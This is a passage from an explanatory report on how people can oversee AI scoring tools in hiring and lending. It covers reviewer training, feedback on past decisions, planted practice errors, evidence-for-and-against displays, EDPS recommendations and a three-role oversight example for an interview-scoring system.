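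Recruiters seem to need such training. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an experiment in which about 60% of people who saw a biased hiring algorithm missed the bias even when asked about it. The paper recommends teaching recruiters that scores can change with a candidate's demographic group, vary for no good reason, and depend on superficial features of a CV. An employer could teach recruiters about the unjustified variation in a few minutes by showing them the different scores its own tool gave to ten copies of the same CV.

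A general warning is probably not enough. The Joint Research Centre told the bankers and recruiters in its study that one AI could discriminate, but the AI's advice still influenced them. Reviewers also have to apply what they learned when they make a decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompting doctors during diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand.

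Of the remedies tested, practice with a chatbot that teaches the limits of a model's explanations has the clearest evidence of improving people's scores on tests of understanding. But the credit experiment that tested it didn't measure whether people then caught more errors. Employers would also have to update the training whenever the tool changes, which could be every month for Talenteria's customers.

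### Feedback on past decisions

Bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted to know how the AI's earlier recommendations had turned out. Such feedback affects people's trust. *First Impressions* cites a speed-dating experiment in which people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. But a reviewer can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which outputs to reject.

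Feedback on individual cases might teach this, but some of Baer and colleagues' participants learned nothing from it. After the Chinese lender began evaluating its officers on default rates, they got no better at judging when the model was right.

In lending, the feedback is also one-sided, because analysts never learn which refused applicants would have repaid. According to an article by the Minneapolis Fed, part of the US central bank, this may make decision-makers too harsh. More feedback of this kind could make the problem worse. A bank could instead tell analysts about mistakes it can verify whether or not the applicant got the loan, such as a report of a missed payment that the credit bureau later withdrew.

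### Planted errors as practice

People find it hard to stay alert when errors are rare, and recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study checked less carefully when their AI was better. The planted errors described earlier, which measure attention, may also help maintain it. The EDPS cites X-ray security screening, where software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them.

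If one loan file in 100 contains a visible mistake, adding two false files for every 100 real ones almost triples the rate at which analysts come across an error, and adds about 2% to their work. The EDPS gives no figure for how much the practice improves detection, and a bank can't assume that the benefit carries over from X-ray images to loan files. Analysts would also practise only on errors that someone thought to plant, so they might get better at spotting a false missed payment without becoming any more likely to ask whether the applicant is on parental leave.

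### Evidence for and against

Most tools give a recommendation and then justify it, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that software instead present evidence for and against each option and leave the conclusion to the person. He called this evaluative AI.

One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence. For a fact e and a hypothesis h, such as "this applicant will default", it is

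log [ P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false) ]

Suppose 30% of past defaulters had a missed payment on record, compared with 10% of borrowers who repaid. The weight of a missed payment is the natural logarithm of the ratio 30/10, which is about 1.1 in favour of default. If 20% of defaulters and 40% of borrowers who repaid had been in their job for over five years, a long job history has a weight of about −0.7, which counts against default. An analyst would see both facts and their weights, but no advice to approve or refuse.

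*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested this approach in two experiments. People using it decided more accurately and relied less on wrong outputs than those who got a recommendation with an explanation, but they failed to use good information from the AI slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Its participants saw the evidence only if they asked for it, and they made little use of it, which may explain the difference.

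Participants in *From Evidence to Decision* also focused more on the evidence and less on what they already knew. That might make loan officers more consistent, but it could also remove one of the main reasons to have them, since they may have information the system doesn't have.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's recommendations

Many of the EDPS's recommendations concern the employer more than the reviewer. The EDPS says staff should have enough time for each case and be able to override the system without fear of consequences. Where staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations, it says the organisation should treat the decisions as automated by default. It also recommends that outside auditors regularly check how far staff follow the system. The EDPS mentions a Spanish tool for assessing domestic violence risk, whose recommendations police followed in 95% of cases, and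 acknowledges that such a figure may reflect justified trust.

For critical decisions, the EDPS suggests the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person assesses the case. That person can either check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case without knowing it. Independent judgment seems better suited to hiring, provided the second recruiter doesn't see the AI's score either, since a wrong score could mislead both recruiters.

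These recommendations draw on research and past failures, but the EDPS did not test them together. The EDPS also warns that human review can't make up for a defective system and that organisations should not use some systems at all, such as emotion recognition in recruitment.

### Three overseers for an interview-scoring AI

Gaube and colleagues' framework divides oversight among people who check single outputs, people who check the system as a whole, and people who enforce the rules. Their hiring example is an AI that scores videos applicants record of themselves answering interview questions. One part of the software transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the score to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview.

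The known weakness is transcription. Poor sound causes errors, and the problem is worse for applicants whose first language isn't English. A good answer can get a low score because the software transcribed it incorrectly.

| Overseer | What they check | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Sound quality, transcription errors and accent for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant themselves |
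| Technician | Accuracy and fairness measures across all applicants | Warn the others; stop the AI |
| Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are fairness problems | Warn the others; stop the AI; propose solutions |

Suppose an applicant with a poor microphone scores 45. A tool warns the manager that the transcript is unreliable, so the manager watches the recording, judges the answers directly and reports the problem. The technician then checks whether scores are lower for other applicants with poor sound or a different first language, and can switch the AI off if they are. The compliance officer decides whether the pattern amounts to unfair treatment.

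The manager only needs to know when the score is likely to be wrong, not how the AI turned the answers into a 45. The tool points to evidence that the manager can check by listening. This is much more realistic than expecting the manager to understand the whole model.

The warning may be harder to build than it appears in the example. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the applicant spoke. Someone has to transcribe the recording by hand to calculate it exactly. A live tool can only estimate it, and its estimates may be worst for the accents the software transcribes least accurately.

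Even an accurate transcript would not show whether the 1,000 earlier applicants were a good basis for scoring anyone. The example also gives overseers no rule for when to act, such as ignoring the score if more than 15% of the words are wrong. A clear threshold would help the manager, who has many applicants, little time and a boss who expects quick results.

Gaube and colleagues used the example to test whether their template was practical. They did not measure whether this arrangement catches more errors. Filling in the template revealed a risk that two of the overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

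### Single cases or patterns across many

The technician can see problems that the manager can't. Suppose the AI passes 40% of native English speakers and 30% of other applicants. A manager who reviews 20 people from each group sees eight native speakers and six others pass, a difference that could easily be chance. A technician who looks at 200 from each group sees 80 and 60 pass, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The technician could then correct a sample of transcripts by hand and rescore them. If the gap shrinks, transcription errors caused at least part of it.

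The main argument for moving effort from checking single files to checking patterns across many is that correcting a wrong weight or a bias helps every later applicant. Checking patterns also doesn't depend on a reviewer's ability to spot a few wrong scores.

People who decide single cases can also be told what others learn from the pattern across cases. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had 48 people make parole decisions alone, with an AI, and with an AI plus explanations based on formal definitions of fairness. As the title indicates, decisions were fairer with these explanations. The trial was small and about parole, so lenders and employers would need to repeat it with their own decisions.

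The reply is that applicants are owed attention to their own case. By the time a technician finds the gap, the company has already rejected people because of it. The EDPS raises a similar objection to reviewing only a sample of decisions, because people outside the sample get no review and may suffer errors that nobody notices. It recommends samples that represent different groups, closer checks on risky or uncertain cases, and openness about how the organisation chooses the samples.

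Statistics are also poor at revealing errors that affect people in rare circumstances. If three of a bank's 5,000 applicants are parents on leave, wrongly refusing all three barely changes any average. Only someone who looks at a parent's file or hears from the parent is likely to notice the error. The law also limits the shift away from individual review, because UK employers that stop reviewing each candidate must provide the safeguards for automated decisions.

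But a reviewer can attend to a person's case without checking the score. An analyst who phones the parent and asks about the drop in income gives the application more attention than one who spends the same ten minutes studying a chart of factor weights. The EDPS also wants organisations to collect feedback and appeals from the people affected and use them to improve the system. If a bank upholds several appeals from parents on leave, it can add a question about leave to the application form so that later applicants won't need to appeal.
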